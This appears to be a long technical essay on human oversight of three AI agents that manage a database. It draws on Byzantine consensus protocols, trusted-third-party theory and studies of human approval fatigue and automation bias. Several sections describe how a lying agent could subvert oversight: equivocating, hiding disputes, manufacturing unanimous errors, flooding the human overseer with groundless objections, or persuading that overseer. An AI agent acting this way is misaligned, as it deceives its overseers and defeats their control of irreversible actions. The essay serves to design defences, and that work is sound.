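If H also counts the votes, the agents only have to follow the result. A two-out-of-three majority masks one faulty agent, whether it has crashed, made a mistake or lied. With a trusted counter and a deadline for votes, 2f + 1 agents are enough to mask f faulty ones. If A and B are honest but disagree, C's vote decides the outcome. Either choice satisfies validity because an honest agent proposed it.

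Counting answers takes no judgement, so operators usually leave it to an orchestrator, an ordinary program that puts the same question to several agents and picks the most common answer. Such a program is already a trusted third party. deVadoss and Artzt suggest a dedicated voter component in one version of their architecture, and in their self-driving car example a central controller acts only when enough modules agree. They ask for 3f + 1 modules, or four to mask one fault, but with a trusted voter three are enough. However, no other part of the system masks a fault in the voter. If it crashes, the agents get no decision, and an attacker who takes it over can control the decision without corrupting any agent.

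Running PBFT among agents whose orchestrator can override them therefore adds little protection. The orchestrator may also relay questions to H and answers back. An attacker who controls it could show H a harmless script and tell the agents that H approved a different one. To prevent this, H can read the script on a separate device, which computes a digest of the exact text and signs it together with H's answer. The harnesses then check both before acting.

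### Settling disputes

H can also stay out of routine decisions. If all three agents sign approvals, they migrate on their own. Otherwise, they ask H, and H may follow the majority or investigate, for example by restoring the backup.

Cryptographers call this optimistic use of a third party. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner developed it in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* for two players who want to swap signed items, such as an electronic cheque for an airline ticket, so that both get what they want or neither does. Each player can first give the other an encrypted version of its item that only the third party can open. The other player can check that the encryption contains the right item without being able to read it. They then exchange the items themselves. If one fails to arrive, the waiting player can turn to the third party, so two honest players normally don't need it. Either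 player can force a fair end to the exchange without the other's help, as long as the third party is honest and eventually available. Because the third party has little to do, replicating it also takes fewer resources.

Fair exchange and consensus are different problems. Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008) proved in *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* that neither is a harder version of the other when nodes may crash and messages have no time limit. A, B and C therefore need their own rules for calling H.

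An equivocator can hide a dispute from the agents it deceives. Suppose A leads and sends a signed "migrate" to B and a signed "hold" to C. Neither message looks suspicious, so if B and C act on them at once, nobody calls H until the database is corrupted. Before acting, B and C must send each other the signed messages they received from A. According to Bessani and colleagues, PBFT's extra round of messages among the followers serves the same purpose. If the copies conflict, B or C can show them to H as proof that A equivocated. If C's copy doesn't arrive, B must also call H, because a liar can use this kind of delay to split a group of three.

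A dispute can also reach H after an agent has acted. Suppose A, B and C all approve the migration, but C sends its approval only to B. B has all three approvals, so it migrates, and then it loses its connection. A hasn't received C's approval, so it calls H, and C denies having approved. If H rules "hold", A will hold even though B has already migrated.

Before ruling, H should therefore tell all three agents to stop and send the signed approvals they hold. If any agent has a complete set, H must rule "migrate". If all three reply and none has a complete set, no honest agent has acted, and H can choose either action. If B does not reply, H cannot tell from A's and C's replies whether B has acted. H must then wait for B, or cut off B's access to the database and check what B has written. H also needs a permanent record of each ruling. The third party described by Asokan and colleagues likewise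 updates its records with each request and handles one request at a time.

In *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (2003), Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved that in any fair, optimistic and timely contract-signing protocol, a player who takes the optimistic approach, waiting before calling the third party, gives the other player an advantage. In the database example, while A and B wait for C's approval, C alone controls whether the migration proceeds immediately or goes to H.

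### Approving every action

H's strongest role is to approve every action before it happens, because this is the only one of the four duties that can restrain a faulty agent's own actions. In the other three, honest agents obey H, but C can ignore H and write to the database if it has the password. To prevent this, the database must refuse any change without H's signature, and no agent may have a way around the check. Then even three faulty agents cannot migrate without H's approval, though they can still give H false information or refuse to propose anything useful.

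H must make one decision for the whole group. If A and C submit separate requests, H might approve A's migration in the morning and refuse C's in the afternoon, leaving the agents on different layouts. H also has to read every script, which takes time and may make careless approvals more likely.

### When H is absent, mistaken or impersonated

The consequences of losing H depend on the duty.

| H's duty | Faulty agents survived, out of three | H is absent | H is mistaken | An impostor answers as H |
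|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaying | One | No votes arrive, so nobody decides | Agents may agree on the wrong choice, or split if their lists differ | Different lists can split the agents |
| Counting | One | Nobody decides | All honest agents follow the wrong count | The impostor picks the result or splits the agents |
| Settling disputes | One if H follows the majority; two if H can establish the facts | Unanimous decisions continue, but disputes remain open | Honest agents follow a bad ruling, which may conflict with what one has already done | The impostor controls every disputed decision |
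| Approving every action | Three, if the database enforces approval | Every action stops | A harmful action proceeds, or a useful one does not | Any proposed action can proceed |

If each agent chooses a default when H seems absent, the agents can act on different decisions. Suppose every harness holds if it has no answer from H after ten minutes. H answers "migrate" after nine. The message reaches A immediately but takes two minutes to reach B, so A migrates and B holds. The default must come from one place, such as a program on H's side that sends "hold" if H misses the deadline. Until an answer arrives, the agents should write nothing. A deputy who answers for H creates the same danger unless H and the deputy use one record in which only the first ruling counts.

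An honest person can also equivocate by accident. H might tell A "migrate" in one chat window, reconsider, and tell B "hold" in another. To avoid this, H should sign one answer, and a program should copy it to all three agents. The signed answer should include the question it settles, so that an attacker can't reuse an old answer for a new question.

### H as a fourth voter

H could instead join A, B and C as an ordinary fourth voter in PBFT, which would then tolerate a fault in any one of the four, including H. A program on H's device would send the protocol's messages, and H would only approve or reject each proposal.

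| What goes wrong | H is trusted to count the votes | H is the fourth PBFT voter |
|---|---|---|
| C lies | A and B still reach the same decision | A, B and H can still decide together |
| H is asleep | Nobody decides | A, B and C can decide without H |
| An impostor answers as H | The impostor controls the result | A, B and C can outvote the impostor |
| C lies and H is asleep | Nobody decides | A and B can decide only if C cooperates |
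| C lies and an impostor answers as H | The impostor controls the result | Two voters are faulty, so A and B may split |

As a fourth voter, H loses the power to overrule the agents. A, B and C make up a quorum of three, so they can migrate even if H has found a flaw in the script and votes against the migration. Operators could give H a veto by requiring H's vote for every decision, but then the group would again stop whenever H was absent, and H could block a sound decision by mistake.

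### The case against trusted third parties

In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (Szabo, 2001), the computer scientist Nick Szabo argues that designers often deal with a security problem by assuming that a trusted third party will handle it. This assumption introduces a new weakness, which somebody must repair by other means, such as audits and staff checks. Szabo had helped build a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Such companies charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the security software cost users only a few dollars. Some now issue certificates for free, but browsers still depend on these companies.

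Szabo favours a suggestion by Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others to replace the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". A designer would then say that A, B and C are vulnerable to H. Szabo recommends listing exactly what a third party must and must not do, and estimating the cost, before designing the protocol. In the database example, the cost includes H's time on call, a deputy and a protected device. This approach favours narrow duties, because an H who only relays signed votes can do less damage than one who may order any change to the database.

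The alternatives to H also require trust. Szabo concedes that every security protocol has holes of this kind. With four nodes, PBFT depends on at most one being faulty and on the voters having one another's correct keys. *Fair exchange in the blockchain* (Roscoe, Chen and Wang, 2018) calls a blockchain "a sort of trusted third party built out of many untrusted parties". Such a system protects its users from any single participant, but not from a large enough group of them. An operator can therefore only choose what to trust, and one careful person may be a better choice than four agents that share a model and a server.

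A duty needs a person only if it requires human knowledge. *The God Protocols* (Szabo, 1997) describes a perfect intermediary who receives everyone's inputs and returns only the correct outputs. Cryptographic protocols can in principle replace any intermediary that follows an algorithm, but not a person who contributes insight or knowledge a computer can't provide. Relaying and counting follow fixed rules, so software can do both. Settling a dispute may require H to know something the agents do not, such as whether the company can tolerate an outage that afternoon.

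### When agents can replace H by talking

Researchers in game theory and computer science have studied when players can get the same results without a mediator, just by exchanging messages, which they call cheap talk. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) allows for two kinds of misbehaviour. Up to k players may work together and break the rules if it benefits them, and up to t others may have unexpected aims and do anything.

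Suppose three players each hold one piece of a secret number, and all three pieces are needed to recover it. Each player wants to learn the secret but may be tempted to take the others' pieces and withhold its own. A mediator can prevent this by dealing new pieces every round, usually of a dummy value and occasionally of the real secret. The players learn which it was only after exchanging their pieces, and anyone who withholds a piece in a dummy round ends the game without learning the secret. If real rounds are rare enough, each player does better by sharing its piece. The players can then replace the mediator with a joint cryptographic computation.

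Replacing a mediator is easier if the players have a punishment strategy, a response that leaves cheaters worse off than if they had followed the rules. The threat of punishment can deter an agent whose owner would lose access to the database. It won't deter an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions, so that agent counts towards t.

*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) completed the list of conditions under which a trusted third party can be replaced when messages arrive on time. The table applies the paper's thresholds to three agents. "Approximately" means the result allows a small error, so an agent may still gain slightly by breaking the rules.

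| What the agents have besides private messages | Number of agents needed | One malicious agent (k = 0, t = 1) | One self-interested agent (k = 1, t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n > 3k + 3t | No | No |
| A punishment strategy and known preferences | n > 2k + 3t | No | Yes |
| A broadcast channel | n > 2k + 2t | Approximately | Approximately |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | No | Approximately |
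| Cryptography and a trusted list of public keys | n > k + t | Approximately | Approximately |

Three agents can therefore replace a mediator despite one malicious agent only if they have a broadcast channel or a trusted list of keys. H provides a broadcast channel by relaying messages, so a trusted relay can be enough. If one agent is malicious and another is self-interested, only the trusted list works, because k + t is 2. A "no" means that the agents cannot replace the mediator in at least one game, though they may be able to in others.

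Three players with a punishment strategy can tolerate one self-interested player among them, but not always within a fixed number of rounds. The 2007 paper shows that under any fixed limit, the threat of punishment must eventually stop working. Protocols can avoid this by making the number of rounds random, and the average number can still be small. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) considers a stricter standard, under which players must also have good reason to carry out their threats. Tolerating one self-interested player then requires, in general, at least four players in total, and four are enough if messages arrive on time.

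Without deadlines, replacing a mediator requires more agents. The 2018 paper by Abraham and colleagues shows that more than 4(k + t) players can replace a mediator exactly, and *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that no smaller number is enough in general. Tolerating one malicious agent therefore requires five agents in total, or four if the players accept a small error. Three do not meet even the lowest threshold in the 2018 paper, n > 2k + 3t, which also assumes a punishment strategy. The exact result requires more agents than PBFT does because replacing a mediator can be harder than reaching consensus. For example, a mediator can use the players' inputs without revealing them to one another.

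In the 2007 paper, Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a list of keys moves trust from the mediator to that list. They suggest that people may still find the list more trustworthy and easier to work with than a mediator. In the database example, somebody must register the correct keys for A, B and C, and a dishonest registrar could add false ones. H could register the keys once, before the agents start, and would not have to be on call for later decisions.

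## How dependable is a human who settles the agents' disputes?

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, act alone when they are unanimous and otherwise ask a human oracle, H, to settle the dispute. Asking H is worthwhile only if H is available, is right more often than the agents' own majority, and sees evidence that no liar has shaped.

### When H beats a majority vote

Suppose each decision has a right answer, yes or no, and each agent errs 5% of the time, independently of the others. The agents are unanimous when all three are right or all three are wrong:

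0.95³ + 0.05³ = 0.8575

They disagree on the other 14.25%, so H settles about 143 disputes in every 1,000 decisions. One agent is wrong in about 135 of these, and two are wrong in about seven. A majority vote would therefore settle 5% of the disputes wrongly, which is the same as one agent's error rate. The two rates are equal for any error rate p, because a split has probability 3p(1 − p), a split with a wrong majority has probability 3p²(1 − p), and the second divided by the first is p. H does better than a majority vote only if H gets fewer than 5% of the disputes wrong.

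| H's error rate on disputes | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 |
| 5% (equal to a majority vote) | 7.3 |
| 10% | 14.4 |
| 20% | 28.6 |
| 35% (equal to one agent deciding alone) | 50.0 |

The calculation assumes that all decisions are equally hard. Real disputes tend to concentrate on hard questions, which the majority gets wrong more often. When Kota's three agents split over prediction-market questions, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time, so a person who was right on 70% of those questions would have helped. But H may find the same questions hard. An operator can test whether H does better than the agents' majority by having H rule on past disputes with known answers.

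### Errors that never reach H

H cannot correct a unanimous mistake, because H is consulted only when the agents disagree. With independent errors, all three agents are wrong together only once in 8,000 decisions. But if a common cause misleads all three 2% of the time, as in the example used for the fourth agent, 1,000 decisions produce 87 disputes and 20 unanimous errors. Even a perfect H would leave those 20 wrong, only slightly fewer than the 22.7 that a majority vote gets wrong.

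A lying agent can increase the number of unanimous errors. Suppose C knows the right answer, agrees with A and B whenever both are wrong, and objects whenever both are right. Unanimous errors then rise from 0.125 to 2.5 per 1,000 decisions, and H receives the other 997.5 as disputes.

H could check a random sample of the unanimous decisions. In the example with a shared cause, checking 5% of them adds about 46 cases per 1,000 decisions and catches about one of the 20 errors. Over time this would reveal that the agents share a weakness, but it would prevent little damage. Sending H every irreversible action, even when the agents agree on it, protects the database better. It may also add little to H's workload. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's programming interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.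 Agents that administer a database probably take such actions more often.

### How carefully people approve requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

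Most approval requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To test how well people notice danger, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier model that reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

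The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no data of their own to lose, so an administrator guarding a real database may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support making the classifier the default. But the decline over a session matters for H, who may have to settle many disputes in one day.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That suits work that a user can undo, but H can no longer step in once an irreversible migration has finished.

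The form of the request also seems to matter. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. H should therefore receive one question about the whole migration rather than a separate request for each command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and recommends making it clearer what an action's consequences are and whether it can be undone.

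Reducing the number of requests is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved or rejected every action separately. The other first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members had mostly chosen "ask" and then said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people had approved 133. The two groups' procedures differed in several ways, so the study does not show which difference weakened the protection.

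### Trusting a machine too much or too little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Expertise reduces this bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, to establish the system's credibility. A human who has watched the agents perform well for months has a similar reason to trust them.

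The kind of error also affects whether people catch it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. People sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though the bonus was small. People who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections. This suggests that rejecting a script should take H no more work than approving it. A form that demands a full explanation only for "hold" would favour "migrate".

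People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Either error can make H's ruling in a dispute worse than the majority's.

### Judging between agents that disagree

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) is the study closest to H's situation with A, B and C. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave a first answer, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

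| Panel of three AIs | All three agree | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer | 56–84% | 28–44% |
| Participants who had been right kept their answer against a wrong majority | 21–42% | 60–75% |
| Final answers were right when participants had first disagreed with the majority | 53–57% | 47–51% |

The ranges cover the three tasks. A single dissenting AI made people much better at resisting a wrong majority, but also less willing to accept a right one. When the panel was split and the participant had first disagreed with its majority, the final answer was right about half the time. Unanimity can also mislead people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people judging used-car prices were reassured when parts of an AI's advice agreed, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether the parts agreed or not.

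People judge more accurately when they read an argument for each side than when they read only one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about little-known technologies, and human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern for claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after judges heard one side.

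An H who was right on 70.1% of disputes would produce about 43 wrong decisions per 1,000 in the example with independent errors, six times as many as a majority vote. But the judges in these studies were lay people who answered questions chosen to be difficult and could not run tests. A database administrator who can restore the backup should do far better. Still, the studies suggest that H should not settle disputes based on the agents' arguments alone.

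For the most serious disputes, an operator could ask several people. Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, and reached 65.3% accuracy. Letting the judges discuss the question did not measurably improve accuracy, so the people should vote separately. Judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. An H who is unsure should be able to postpone the ruling and investigate.

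### Evidence that a liar cannot write

Suppose A tells H that the backup is missing, C says it is complete, and B, which has read only C's report, sides with C. H would receive the same three messages whether A or C was lying. If H sees nothing else, H cannot tell which one is lying, however carefully H reads the messages, just as a lieutenant with two conflicting orders cannot identify the traitor. H can count the votes, which a program does with less effort, or follow the more persuasive agent, which may be the liar. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time after a lone AI argued against it.

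Logs written by an agent have the same weakness. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 employees of a technology company using a web-browsing agent. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser contained two. In a later test, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not make them noticeably more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

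H therefore needs direct access to the system's state, such as a read-only database account and permission to test the backup. The raw logs should come from the database and the backup service, and the agents should not be able to edit them. If an attacker controls C's harness, a log from that harness is no better evidence than a statement by C.

H should also look at the script and the system before reading the agents' arguments. Anthropic designed its classifier on a similar principle. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included that material, the classifier became worse at catching actions the user had not authorised.

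The same applies to the agents' votes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's mistakes if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task unaided. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two procedures using over 41,000 recorded human decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. In the first, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the second, a person and the AI judged separately, and another person, who had not seen the AI's answer, broke any tie. The second procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it took more of people's time because 22–49% of cases needed a tiebreaker.

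Finally, H and the agents need an authenticated channel, on which each side can verify who sent a message. Each agent needs its own route to H, so that C cannot suppress or reword A's objection. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them, which is a reason not to rely on H to recognise a suspicious message. The research also shows that the action a person approves can differ from the one the agent carries out. H's signature on the exact script guards against this danger.

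### When disputes queue

The judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues spent about 11 minutes on each case. At that pace, H could settle about 5.5 disputes an hour, the number that 38 decisions produce when agents disagree on 14.25% of them. Disputes start to queue well before that point, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying times per case, the average wait before H starts on a dispute is

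wait = 11 minutes × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of H's time that disputes take up.

| Decisions per hour | Share of H's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 50% | 11 minutes |
| 31 | 80% | 44 minutes |
| 34 | 90% | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| 36 | 95% | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| More than 38 | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

Restoring a backup may take an hour instead of 11 minutes, in which case seven decisions an hour would fill all of H's time. The table also assumes that H never sleeps, but a dispute that begins at 11 p.m. may wait until morning.

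A liar can create the queue on purpose. If C objects to every decision that A and B get right, and H needs 11 minutes to settle each dispute, fewer than six decisions an hour are enough to overload H. The extra disputes delay urgent ones and may also make H careless, as the long sessions did to Anthropic's testers. H should therefore record how often each agent's objections are groundless, and suspend an agent that raises too many groundless ones. The other agents should not start ignoring C on their own, because C may have sent them different numbers of objections, and one might stop waiting for C's vote before the other does.

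### What the agents do until H answers

During a dispute, the agents can't write to the tables it affects, but they can still read data, collect logs for H and test the script on a copy. No agent should start on the disputed action to save time, since even a harmless-looking first step, such as renaming a column, may commit the other agents to it.

Existing systems also treat a missing answer as a refusal. Anthropic's classifier hands control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running where no user can be asked, the system ends the process. When a rule is missing or a classification fails, Yan's prototype always prompts the user instead of approving the action automatically.

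A group that must eventually resume work needs a default decision as well as a pause. For the database, the "hold" that H's program sends after a missed deadline is usually the safer choice, because the company can migrate later but may be unable to reverse a bad migration. Before sending it, the program must make the same checks H would make before ruling, in case an agent has already migrated. If H wakes up and prefers "migrate", that is a new question and requires a new vote.

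The deadline should depend on how much harm the pause does. A shop whose database accepts no writes loses orders by the minute, so it needs a short deadline and a deputy who can be woken. An internal archive can wait until Monday. A fixed default also gives a lying agent some influence, because C can make the group hold just by objecting while H is asleep. The operator can limit this by scheduling votes on planned migrations for H's working hours and by having H review every default that took effect overnight.

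### What a person adds

H may know things that aren't in any log, such as that the auditors arrive tomorrow or that the sales team depends on an old column. Anthropic found that the most common reason users interrupted Claude Code, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the company's automated reviewer, which lacks such knowledge, let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, which the user could have said at once.

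A person's mistakes also overlap less with the models' mistakes than another model's would, though the overlap is considerable. Spiro compared forecasters and found much lower error correlations among people than among models. In the data Berger and colleagues analysed, independent human tiebreakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time but rejected a wrong one only 47% of the time. Some cases evidently mislead both people and models. H's independence is therefore most useful when H checks different evidence, such as a restored backup, and least useful when H reads the same status page as the agents.

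Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable for a decision, and that the European AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes uses. Accountability gives H a reason to refuse a doubtful migration, provided that H has the time and access to examine it. Anthropic argues that automated review catches more than the average user does, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and migrating a company's live database is such a change.

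## Are signatures and deadlines enough for three nodes?

Three nodes can tolerate one lying node without a trusted third party if they sign their messages and every message between honest nodes arrives within a known time limit. Signatures prevent a lying node from forging another node's messages, and the time limit lets honest nodes compare what they received before they act. Lamport and colleagues (1982) gave a signed-message algorithm for any number of generals. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) greatly reduced the number of messages that large groups need. Both protocols depend on the time limit for safety, so a network failure at the wrong moment can corrupt the database.

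### Two rounds between three agents

Suppose A is the commander, B and C are its lieutenants, and each round lasts one minute, the longest a message can take. The Dolev–Strong protocol then works as follows.

1. *Round 1.* A signs its order and sends it to B and C. During this round, a lieutenant accepts any order that carries A's signature.
2. *Round 2.* Each lieutenant adds its own signature to any order it accepted and sends the result to the other. During this round, a lieutenant accepts an order only if it carries both A's signature and the other lieutenant's.
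3. *Decision.* A lieutenant that has accepted exactly one order follows it. A lieutenant that has accepted none, or two different ones, follows a default, here "hold".

If A is honest and orders "migrate", a lying C cannot show B a "hold" order signed by A. C can pass on the genuine order or stay silent, and B migrates either way.

Now suppose A is the liar and sends a signed "migrate" to B and a signed "hold" to C. After round 2, B and C each have both orders, so they hold. They also know that A lied, because only A could have signed the two orders, and they can prove it to anyone who has A's public key. With unsigned messages, B could not have told whether A or C was lying.

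The proof is valid only if every order names the decision it belongs to. Otherwise C could combine the "migrate" that A signed on Monday with the "hold" it signed on Tuesday and frame an honest A. Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering the values because a liar can easily copy a signature it has already seen.

The agents can reach consensus by each acting as commander once and then following the majority, as in the four-agent algorithm. If A and B both started with "migrate", C cannot outvote them, and if C sends them different values, both count its value as "hold". The three exchanges can run at the same time and take 12 messages in total, compared with 36 for four agents without signatures.

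### Why round 2 requires a second signature

A liar can also reveal an order too late for the others to share it. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) shows how this defeats a simpler protocol, in which lieutenants accept any order signed by A until the end of round 2. A sends nothing in round 1, then sends a signed "migrate" to B alone in the last seconds of round 2. B accepts the order but has no time to forward it to C, so B migrates and C holds.

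Under the Dolev–Strong rule, B rejects this order because it lacks C's signature, which A cannot forge. If an order with both signatures arrives in round 2 and A is the liar, then C is honest and must have accepted the order in round 1, so both lieutenants have it. If A is honest, it signed only one order, and B received that order in round 1.

In general, an order arriving in round k needs k different signatures, starting with the commander's. To tolerate f liars, the protocol runs for f + 1 rounds. An order accepted in the last round therefore has f + 1 signatures, at least one of them from an honest node that has already sent the order to everyone. Each node forwards at most two different orders, since two are enough to prove that the commander lied.

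Decentralized Thoughts points out that the 1982 description of the signed-message algorithm omits this timing rule. However, Lamport and colleagues give each message a deadline based on its number of signatures in their later discussion of time-outs, which has the same effect.

Three agents cannot drop round 2. Dolev and Strong proved that the minimum of f + 1 rounds applies even with signatures, and even if faulty nodes do nothing worse than fail to pass on messages.

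### How one late message splits A and B

Suppose C is now the commander and is faulty, while A and B are honest lieutenants. Each round still lasts one minute, but one message takes 70 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | C sends a signed "migrate" to A and nothing to B |
| 12:00:05 | A receives the order and accepts it |
| 12:01:00 | Round 2 begins, and A sends the order to B with both signatures |
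| 12:02:00 | Round 2 ends. A has accepted one order, so it migrates. B has accepted none, so it holds |
| 12:02:10 | A's message reaches B |

C only left out one message, without forging anything or telling a direct lie, but another message arrived late. Giridharan and colleagues note that even one message over the delay limit violates synchrony and forces designers to count its sender or recipient as faulty. With C, that makes two faults in a group that can survive only one.

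The agents can reduce this danger by changing the default so that B writes nothing when it has no valid order or two conflicting ones. A still migrates at 12:02, but B adds no old-style records. B stays undecided until someone resolves the matter, so the group gives up termination to protect its data. C can still split the agents if messages between A and B are late in both directions. C sends "migrate" to A and "hold" to B, each accepts a single order, and they act on different orders before they can compare the two.

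### What an outsider can verify

The Dolev–Strong protocol ensures that all honest nodes follow the same order, no matter how many nodes lie. In a group of three, this guarantee is useful only against one liar, because two liars would leave just one honest node, with no other honest node to agree with.

Convincing an outsider is harder. Suppose three of five agents are liars, and a reporting program asks all five which layout the database uses. The two honest agents give the same true answer, but the three liars can agree on a false one. *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #2* (Roughgarden, 2021) explains that a client cannot know whom to believe even if only half the group lies. Signed messages do not settle the matter. An honest agent may have rejected an order because it arrived late, but Decentralized Thoughts points out that a node cannot later prove to a client when it received a message.

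A decision that outsiders can verify therefore needs an honest majority (f < n/2). *Byzantine Consensus in the Partially Authenticated Setting* (Lenzen, Loss and colleagues, 2026) gives the same limit for consensus on starting values. Two dishonest agents among four could behave exactly like honest agents that started with the other value, so nobody could tell which pair's value the group must choose to satisfy the validity requirement.

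Three agents with one liar have an honest majority. After deciding, each agent can sign the result, and an outsider can trust any result signed by two agents because at least one of them is honest. The database can apply the same test by changing its layout only after two agents have signed the decision, so C cannot change it alone, even with a valid password.

### Replication with three nodes

Agents that administer a database for months must make many decisions in sequence. They could repeat the Dolev–Strong protocol with a different commander each time, but *Sync HotStuff* (Abraham, Malkhi and colleagues, 2020) presents a faster method. As in PBFT, a leader proposes each request, but Sync HotStuff needs only 2f + 1 nodes because it assumes a known limit on message delay.

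When a node receives the leader's signed proposal and has seen no conflicting one, it forwards the proposal, votes for it and starts a timer set to twice the maximum delay. If no conflicting proposal appears in that time and the leader has not changed, the node commits, meaning it treats the decision as final.

Suppose messages take at most one minute to arrive, A leads, and B votes for "migrate" at 12:00. B forwards the proposal to C, which receives it by 12:01 and will not vote for "hold" after that. If C had voted for "hold" earlier, it would also have forwarded that proposal, and B would have received it before 12:02. So if B has received no "hold" proposal by 12:02, it knows that C has not voted for "hold" and won't under this leader. A may vote for both, but "hold" needs two votes. Sync HotStuff relies on this wait because two quorums of two nodes may have only the dishonest node in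 common, whereas any two quorums in PBFT share at least one honest node.

If A sends conflicting proposals, its signatures prove that it did, and the other nodes replace it. If A stalls, complaints from two of the three nodes are enough to replace it. The wait delays each decision but hardly affects how many decisions the group can make per second, because the leader can propose the next request while earlier timers are still running. In tests of a group that tolerates one fault, the protocol handled over 280,000 requests per second.

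Abraham and colleagues also proved that if a third or more of the nodes may lie, no protocol can guarantee a decision in less than the maximum delay, however fast the network is. An optional mode skips the wait when more than three quarters of the nodes vote for a proposal, which in a group of three means all of them.

The basic version of Sync HotStuff, like other protocols that assume full synchrony, can lose safety if a single message between honest nodes is late. Abraham and colleagues therefore describe a variant in which a node commits only after a majority of nodes report that they waited and saw no conflict. This variant stays safe as long as fewer than half of the nodes are lying or slow. Three agents can then tolerate one lying node or one slow node, but not one of each.

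### When a liar and a network failure coincide

PBFT needs its fourth node because an attacker may control a lying node and delay messages between honest nodes at the same time. *XFT* (Liu, Viotti and colleagues, 2015) argues that this combination is rare in practice. Its model, cross fault tolerance (XFT), uses 2t + 1 nodes, where t plays the role of f. If no node lies, the group stays safe despite any number of crashes and network failures. If some node does lie, the group stays safe as long as a majority of nodes are honest, running and able to reach one another in time.

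Liu and colleagues call the remaining situation "anarchy", in which at least one node is lying and more than t nodes in total are lying, crashed or cut off. For three agents, t is 1, so one liar and one disconnected honest agent are enough to cause anarchy.

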